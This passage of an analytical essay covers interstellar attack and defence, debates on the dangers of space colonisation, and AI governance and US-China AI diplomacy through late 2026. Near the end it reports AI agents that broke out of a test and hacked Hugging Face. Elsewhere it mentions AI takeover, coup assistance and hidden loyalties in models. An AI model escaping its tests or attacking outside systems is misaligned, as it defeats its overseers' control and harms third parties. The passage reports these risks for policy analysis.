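where D is the distance in light years and v is the projectile's speed as a fraction of the speed of light.

| Distance | Warning at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 light hours, roughly from Neptune to Earth | 27 minutes | 2 minutes |
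| 10 light years | 13 months | 5 weeks |
| 200 light years | 22 years | 2 years |
| 2.5 million light years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

The defender can deflect a projectile instead of destroying it. If the projectile is a light year from an Earth-sized target and moving at 90 per cent of light speed, a sideways push of about 20 centimetres a second makes it miss. Its engines could correct the error, so the defender would also have to blind its sensors or damage the engines, perhaps with lasers. The attacker has to use at least as much energy on each kilogram as a 28-megatonne bomb releases. An invasion fleet would need even more energy because it has to carry the means to slow down, and its exhaust would reveal its position for thousands of years. Wiblin thinks such a fleet could matter only after other weapons had badly weakened the defender.

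The argument that defenders have the advantage is strong at this distance, but the table shows that it weakens quickly as rivals get closer. A laser aimed at a star ten light years away relies on information that will be only 20 years out of date when it hits. A fast projectile might give the defender a few weeks' warning, or none if the defender misses the launch. Defenders also have this advantage only if they have moved most of their people off planets and keep them moving, which a peaceful civilisation might not bother to do.

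Wiblin expects the universe to become a stable patchwork in which whoever settles a galaxy first probably keeps it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much the same of star systems. That would reduce the rewards of later wars but make earlier ones more tempting.

Near Earth, beliefs about attack and defence already influence what states do. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, argues that governments wrongly assume attackers have the advantage in orbit, so they rule out ways to reassure their rivals and adopt policies that make everyone less safe. If he is right, an advantage for defenders would bring peace only once leaders believed it existed.

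### Dangerous tools and fragile settlements

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that expanding into space would make humanity less likely to survive. According to a critical review by Kenneth Roy, a retired engineer, Deudney reasons that whoever can put large structures in orbit can also put large weapons there, and could strike anywhere on Earth within minutes. A country with unchallenged control of orbit could give orders to all the others, which would amount to a world government.

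Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Ćirković cites a traditional estimate that the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid is about one in 100 million a year. Being able to move asteroids therefore makes people safer only if the annual chance of someone deliberately causing such an impact is lower than that. Few governments or companies can be trusted that much, though others might have years to push the asteroid away.

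Deudney also expects settlements to be fragile. One saboteur could let out the air, so the authorities would have reason to watch everyone closely, and small colonies could become totalitarian states. They might then fight one another or Earth. Deudney would keep satellites that protect the environment and help prevent nuclear war, but he would forbid colonies and mining.

Roy replies that most of the technologies Deudney fears will be developed on Earth anyway. Nuclear weapons can be delivered by aircraft, cruise missile or torpedo, so giving up space settlements would not remove them. He also thinks that distant colonies might restrain a tyrannical world government with no rivals left on Earth. But colonies strong enough to resist such a government would also be strong enough to threaten Earth.

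He does share Deudney's worry about fast spacecraft, and says that one the size of the space shuttle could kill a planet at 10 per cent of the speed of light. This is an exaggeration, because a 100-tonne craft at that speed would carry the energy of about 11 billion tonnes of TNT. That is more than all the world's nuclear weapons, but roughly ten thousand times less than the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. A million-tonne freighter at the same speed would come close to matching that impact. Deudney's argument is therefore strongest for a busy solar system, where many people would have powerful engines and Earth would be only days or months away.

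### Fear between strangers

The philosopher Torres is more worried about what happens after people reach other stars. *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018) argues that colonists would evolve and redesign themselves into separate species that could not understand one another's minds and cultures. Some might even doubt that the others were conscious. Because they would understand each other so poorly, these species would face a severe security dilemma.

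Individuals escape this kind of trap by setting up a government, which the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes called a Leviathan. But a government on Earth could not police a planet 20 light years away. It would hear of a crime 20 years late, and ships travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need another 80 years to arrive. Torres also doubts that deterrence would work. There might be billions of species, so the victim of an attack could struggle to work out who was responsible. Even if only one species in a million were aggressive, a billion species would include a thousand aggressors. A peaceful species might also strike first because it feared what a neighbour could do later.

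Danaher restates the argument as two premises, that peace in space needs some kind of Leviathan and that nobody could build one. These premises imply only that colonists could not rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. Danaher objects to treating every barely plausible disaster as a reason for extreme caution. He adds that doing so is itself dangerous, because people who reason this way are the most likely to attack a neighbour over a speculative threat.

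The first premise is also doubtful. States on Earth have no world government, yet most are at peace most of the time. Some scholars attribute this to democracy or trade. Torres replies that nobody can guarantee that colonies will be democratic or trade with one another. That is true, but colonies with nothing to trade might also have little to fight about.

Ćirković argues that distance hinders armies as well as police. If help takes 80 years to reach a colony, so does an invasion force travelling at the same speed. He thinks defenders would have an overwhelming advantage and could destroy whatever the invaders had come to steal. Fanatics could spread their ideas with less effort by radio than by invading. Torres's argument then holds only if fear drives species to attack over long distances, or if some weapons work much better over those distances than law enforcement does. Lasers and fast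 projectiles might, at least against settlements that can't move.

Ćirković is less convincing when he says that aggression comes from natural selection and that future minds will outgrow it. Fear can cause war between rivals who don't want to fight. Competition between copied minds could also favour aggressive ones.

Ćirković also argues that new technology will make people more diverse on Earth too, so if diversity leads to war, Torres's advice would require governments to suppress it there as well as in space. He finds this repugnant, and says that forced uniformity has caused more atrocities than diversity has. Humanity could delay settlement without suppressing diversity on Earth, but he is right that hostile groups can reach each other much more easily on one planet.

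His other objection is that Torres assumes there are no aliens. If aggressive ones exist, staying on Earth keeps everyone in one place that is easy to hit. Wiblin takes some comfort from the fact that nobody has destroyed Earth in the past billion years, which suggests that no hostile civilisation able to do so is nearby.

### Could one rare weapon undo the defence?

A defender's usual advantage means little against a weapon that has to work only once. Torres mentions the extreme case of a particle accelerator powerful enough to start a collapse of empty space, which might be possible if space is not in its most stable state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached without warning. Ćirković replies that the instability is speculation. Cosmic rays have also been colliding for billions of years at higher energies than any existing accelerator reaches,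 without starting a collapse.

If such a weapon were possible, spreading out would increase the danger. Suppose every independent civilisation had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it each century. With a thousand civilisations, the chance that at least one did so would be 0.1 per cent a century. With a million, it would be

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63,

or 63 per cent. The collapse would never reach the most distant galaxies, because the expansion of the universe would carry them away too fast.

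Less exotic weapons would not have this reach. Ćirković calculates that tearing the Milky Way's stars apart from one another would take 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, which is more than 3,000 stars like the Sun would release if all their mass turned into energy. It would also take tens of millions of years. But an attacker could kill the people in a galaxy without destroying it. Breaking Earth apart would take only about as much energy as the Sun emits in a few days. Spreading out still helps against ordinary weapons, because an attacker has to find and hit each settlement.

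Wiblin thinks an attacker's best long-term hope would be to slip a few self-replicating machines past the defences to build an army from local materials. The defender would have to find every one before they multiplied, even while bombardment was destroying its sensors.

Doomsday weapons are most worrying while everyone still lives in one place. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) warn that superintelligence might discover a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build. They think stopping people from building it might take extreme surveillance and cooperation, or one actor with a decisive strategic advantage. Distant settlements could survive a biological device, but only if they already existed when it was used and could manage without Earth.

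### Before anyone can leave

A contest over AI could come decades or centuries before anyone has a self-sufficient home away from Earth. Wiblin thinks people could almost certainly scatter backups of civilisation around the solar system within 1,000 years. A small colony on Mars would hardly change this, since it would need spare parts from Earth and, as Roy points out, probably fresh supplies of plants and microbes. A major war on Earth might therefore kill the colonists slowly even if nobody attacked them.

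Expectations about space could affect decisions well before expansion begins. Drexler wants rivals to draft agreements now in unofficial talks, so that leaders have something to adopt when AI leads them to believe that great abundance is near. He expects arms races to look pointless by then. But leaders who believe that the first settlers will own the stars permanently could instead try to eliminate their rivals before the first ships leave.

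Diminishing returns would ease the commitment problem. A leader with a million units who gives 1 per cent of them, or 10,000 units, to a weaker rival loses only 0.01 on the logarithmic scale, so even a small penalty for breaking the promise could be enough to make the leader keep it. The rival has good reason to take the offer, because it would accept a tenth of that share to avoid an even gamble. But the leader might still break the promise for fear of what the rival could build with its share.

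## Is it worth preparing now?

Many of the dangers described so far depend on technology that nobody has built, so a government could reasonably decide to leave them for later. Forecasts about such technology are often wrong. In 2010, when Shulman wrote about choosing the first emulations, he could not know how far ahead of them AI would get. Experts still disagree widely about when the technology will arrive, as Kreps and Brundage did in 2025.

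Later leaders will know more and have better tools. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of drug research. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, chemists who search by hand today will make a difference only until that happens. The same could be true of research on war and power. Suppose ten people spend ten years on a question about treaties, and then AI systems that can do the work of 1,000 such people become available. The systems could answer the question from scratch in about five weeks, so the early work would save only five weeks.

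Some people would work on alignment now and leave almost all other preparation to AI. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. These people argue that if superintelligence is aligned, people can ask it to design treaties, defences and constitutions, and that if it isn't, it may take over, which would make the other preparations pointless.

### Which problems can later AI solve?

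MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for only some problems. They think a problem can wait if AI able to help with it arrives before the problem does, no good solution becomes impossible in the meantime, and the people in charge will be able and willing to use the AI's help.

Attempts to seize power do not meet the first condition. AI that could help someone stage a coup may come before AI that could help others prevent one, and whoever succeeded would control the later systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of an AI takeover, because an AI system helping people who already have some power would have less to do than one taking over by itself.

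Other problems arise late, but the best chance to deal with them comes early. The norms that governments are now settling for autonomous weapons could affect how many drones they build later. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians serve for years. If an intelligence explosion lasted one year, a country that elects a president every four years would have only a one-in-four chance of holding a presidential election during it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI researchers form a union so that they can refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. That threat would be much weaker once AI could do their jobs.

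Even a few weeks could matter during an intelligence explosion. At ten times the twentieth century's pace, the five weeks that the treaty researchers saved would contain almost a year's worth of events. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, wrote that if the government had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

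The third condition is about people more than technology. Civil servants who do sensitive work in the United States and Britain can't easily use the best AI models, partly because of procurement and data rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend changing those rules and training staff now. Leaders may still ignore good advice, since they often choose advisers for loyalty or shared ideology.

Planning how to defend settlements around other stars can wait. Nobody will need an answer before AI is good enough to help find one, and a plan made today would probably rest on the wrong technology. A launch could be impossible to undo, so governments might still want to agree early that nobody may send settlers out of the solar system without wide approval, though this would only postpone the problem of defence.

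An agreement between the United States and China about what the winner of an AI race may do cannot wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that each could promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it won. Suppose the winner would keep four fifths of all power and resources and the loser would get the rest. Suppose also that each country values a share by its square root, so that four fifths is worth 0.894, one fifth is worth 0.447 and everything is worth 1. Without a deal, the loser gets nothing. A country whose chance of winning is p then prefers the deal whenever

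0.894p + 0.447(1 − p) > p, or p < 0.81.

At even odds, the deal is worth 0.67 to each country, compared with 0.5 without it. A country will refuse the deal if it thinks its chance of winning is above 81 per cent. A country that valued every extra bit of power equally would refuse if it thought its chance was above 50 per cent.

This shows why the two countries should negotiate early, but the deal might not hold, because the winner would get 0.894 by keeping its promise and 1 by breaking it. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that it is very hard to make such promises credible, and they hope AI will help. But the AI that could enforce the deal may arrive only after the winner is clear, and by then the winner would no longer want the deal enforced.

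Early agreements have failed in this way before. In 1899 a conference at The Hague banned dropping bombs from balloons for five years, when nobody could do it effectively. Germany and France were among the powers that did not sign the renewal in 1907, and both sides bombed cities from the air in the First World War. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted much longer, but it left open who owns what a miner extracts. Governments agree more easily to a rule when they give up nothing by it, so their agreement is weak evidence of what they will accept later.

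### Should control of AI come first?

Reducing the risk of war or tyranny can do as much good as work on alignment, even though these dangers matter only if people keep control of AI. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that people lose control and, if they keep it, a 20 per cent chance that war or tyranny ruins the future anyway. The chance of avoiding both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. Halving either risk raises this to 72 per cent.

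Which risk to work on depends partly on how large each one is. If the chance of losing control were 50 per cent, halving it would raise the chance of avoiding both disasters from 40 to 60 per cent, whereas halving the other risk would raise it only to 45 per cent. People who think loss of control is very likely therefore have good reason to work mainly on that. But the choice also depends on how much one more person or dollar would achieve. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the other problems are alarmingly neglected, and the first few people to work on a problem often achieve more than the next few.

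The two kinds of work also overlap, because developers must decide what an aligned system should do as well as how to make it do that. Suppose a system has instructions to obey both the American constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. Its developers have to decide how sure the system must be before it refuses. A perfectly obedient system might help with a coup, while one that refuses too readily might block a legitimate government. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with alignment researchers that such questions matter only if developers can control the system. But they argue that developers will need to know both how to control it and what it should do, and that people can start now on writing down how a system should behave in a crisis.

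Measures against one danger can make another worse. A single AGI project might face less pressure to skip safety work, but it would give a few people control of the best AI. Legal rights for AI systems might give them less reason to rebel, but could rule out some ways of training them. A specialist in one danger could easily recommend something that increases another, which is a good reason for some people to study the dangers together, even if most work on alignment.

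MacAskill and Moorhouse think that faster progress in AI algorithms now could make an intelligence explosion slower when it came, because AI would have fewer easy improvements left to find. People would have more time to react to each change, but alignment researchers would have fewer years before the explosion began. This trade would appeal only to someone who thinks time during the explosion is worth much more than time before it. No one can yet measure how much slower the explosion would be.

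### Can a warning make war more likely?

MacAskill and Moorhouse also want more leaders to understand what an intelligence explosion could do. RAND's work on preventive attack suggests this could be dangerous, because leaders are most likely to attack a rival if they believe that AGI will bring a sudden and lasting military advantage. A persuasive warning could therefore give them a new motive to attack.

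In the earlier example of preventive war, B attacks if it sees more than a one-in-six chance that A will gain an overwhelming advantage and use it. B's leaders put that chance at 20 per cent, partly because they thought it 50 per cent likely that AI could give anyone such an advantage. If they had thought this only 20 per cent likely, the combined chance would have been 8 per cent and B would not have attacked. Experts who persuaded them to raise that estimate from 20 to 50 per cent would therefore have caused the attack.

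Even if the experts told B the truth, B would have kept the peace if it had also become confident enough of A's restraint. Advisers can therefore make a warning safer by pairing it with evidence of a rival's restraint or a proposal for an agreement. They could also explain how uncertain the forecasts are and how long armies might take to make use of AGI.

A warning about losing control may be no safer than one about a rival's victory. It might persuade leaders to slow their own programme, but it could also persuade them to sabotage a foreign one that they considered reckless. By contrast, MacAskill and Moorhouse think leaders who understood how rich everyone could become would worry less about getting a slightly larger share. That depends on leaders caring more about wealth than rank.

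Silence would not remove the danger, because AI companies already tell governments that their technology will be immensely powerful. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse found it remarkable how few decision-makers had recognized the possibility of an intelligence explosion. By November 2026, the American president preferred the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and was telling reporters that "it may be too super", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Leaders now need accuracy more than alarm. Telling them that AGI could matter a great deal, but that nobody knows whether it would let one country disarm another, is more honest and less likely to provoke an attack.

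### What preparation costs if the danger never comes

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which nobody can buy once smoke is coming under the kitchen door. They argue that much of it would cost little if an intelligence explosion never happened. The comparison is fairer for some measures than for others:

| Preparation | What it assumes | Cost if transformative AI never comes |
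|---|---|---|
| Research on AI and conflict | Some findings will apply to technology that does not exist yet | Researchers' time |
| Early warning | Outsiders can measure AI progress, and leaders will act on the results | Small, apart from false alarms |
| Hotlines | Leaders have time to talk and some reason to believe each other | Very small |
| Verification tools | Rivals want a deal but do not trust each other to keep it | Research money and some exposure of secrets |
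| Legal rules | Lawmakers can write rules that fit future technology, and someone will enforce them | Potentially large if the rules slow useful AI |

Research is cheap, and a good idea can stay useful even if the forecast that inspired it turns out to be wrong. Shulman designed his forgetful inspectors as emulations, but an AI system could do the same job. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest using similarly forgetful AI delegates to negotiate deals that involve secrets. Research tied closely to one technology is more likely to be wasted, and nobody can be sure beforehand whether their work will apply to other technologies.

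Early warning is useful because leaders may get used to each small advance in AI and never decide that the situation is urgent. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that governments agree in advance on a trigger, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. That would be hard to measure, since even METR's study of Anthropic's internal data left a lot of doubt about how much AI had sped up research there. A nervous rival might also use a public trigger to decide when to attack. Governments could reduce that risk by agreeing that the trigger would start talks or inspections.

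Hotlines would be worth having even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American government needed about half a day to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev, and the two countries set up a direct link the following year. Leaders can use a hotline to correct a misunderstanding if they have hours to talk, but not to stop automated weapons that react to one another within seconds. A hotline also doesn't reduce a threat that both sides already understand.

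Verification tools are useful only if governments want an agreement, but the tools take a long time to build and governments may want an agreement suddenly. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that written rules for how an AI system behaves could also help. If China could confirm that an American military system would refuse to attack first, it would have less reason to fear the system. This is hard to confirm because developers can't yet guarantee how a model will behave in a situation nobody has tested. Better methods for confirming it would also help developers keep control of their own systems, so the money spent on them would not be wasted if no treaty followed.

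Legal rules vary more than other preparations in how much harm they could do. A rule that every developer must test its models for dangerous abilities could prevent accidents, but if only one country adopted it, developers elsewhere might get ahead. If the rule delayed a medical breakthrough by a year and the danger never came, patients would have waited an extra year for no benefit. Rules that take effect only after an agreed event, like those some people propose for space resources, avoid most of this harm, but the countries bound by them may change their minds when the event comes.

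Home insurance pays out fairly reliably after a fire, but a treaty or a hotline may fail when someone needs it, so low cost alone doesn't justify a measure. Hotlines, verification research and better AI tools for officials look like the safest investments, because they would be useful even if AI changed things only gradually.

### What governments had done by late 2026

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Good auditors might notice that a company was losing control of a system, or that someone had given the system a hidden loyalty. But the accord is voluntary, so a company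 that fell behind its competitors could ignore it without breaking the law. It also doesn't directly affect what governments do with AI.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 the two countries held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed at the White House to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

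The incident channel could prevent a war that neither side wanted. If American AI agents broke out of a test and hacked a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, China might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick warning could prevent that mistake if Americans noticed the escape first and China believed them. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

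In a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before their release. Exchanging test methods would help with loss of control and misuse without requiring either country to reveal how it builds its best systems. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

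聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that China and the US had confirmed the November round of talks for the 27th, but there is no public confirmation that it took place. Trump and Xi did discuss AI on 19 November in Shenzhen, at their third summit of the year. Afterwards Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, although he had long opposed restrictions. As WGCU notes, he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

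Bessent said the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding covered only nuclear weapons, so this one could do more to prevent a flash war. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that it appears in no written statement from the summit. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that AI should stay under human control, and did not mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

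Nobody has defined a major operation, or said whether a person must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. A commander who approved hundreds of strikes a minute would satisfy the rule without using any judgement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions belong to people. He also said that few concrete scenarios yet exist of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and that people should develop them "before paying a terrible price". Researchers could write such scenarios now at very little cost.

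All these measures between the two countries deal mainly with accidents and misunderstandings, and none would reassure a government that had correctly concluded its rival was about to become much stronger. The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said the agreement on military AI would not affect the competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The joint guardrails could in principle limit how either country used such a lead, but by late November they were only a promise to negotiate.
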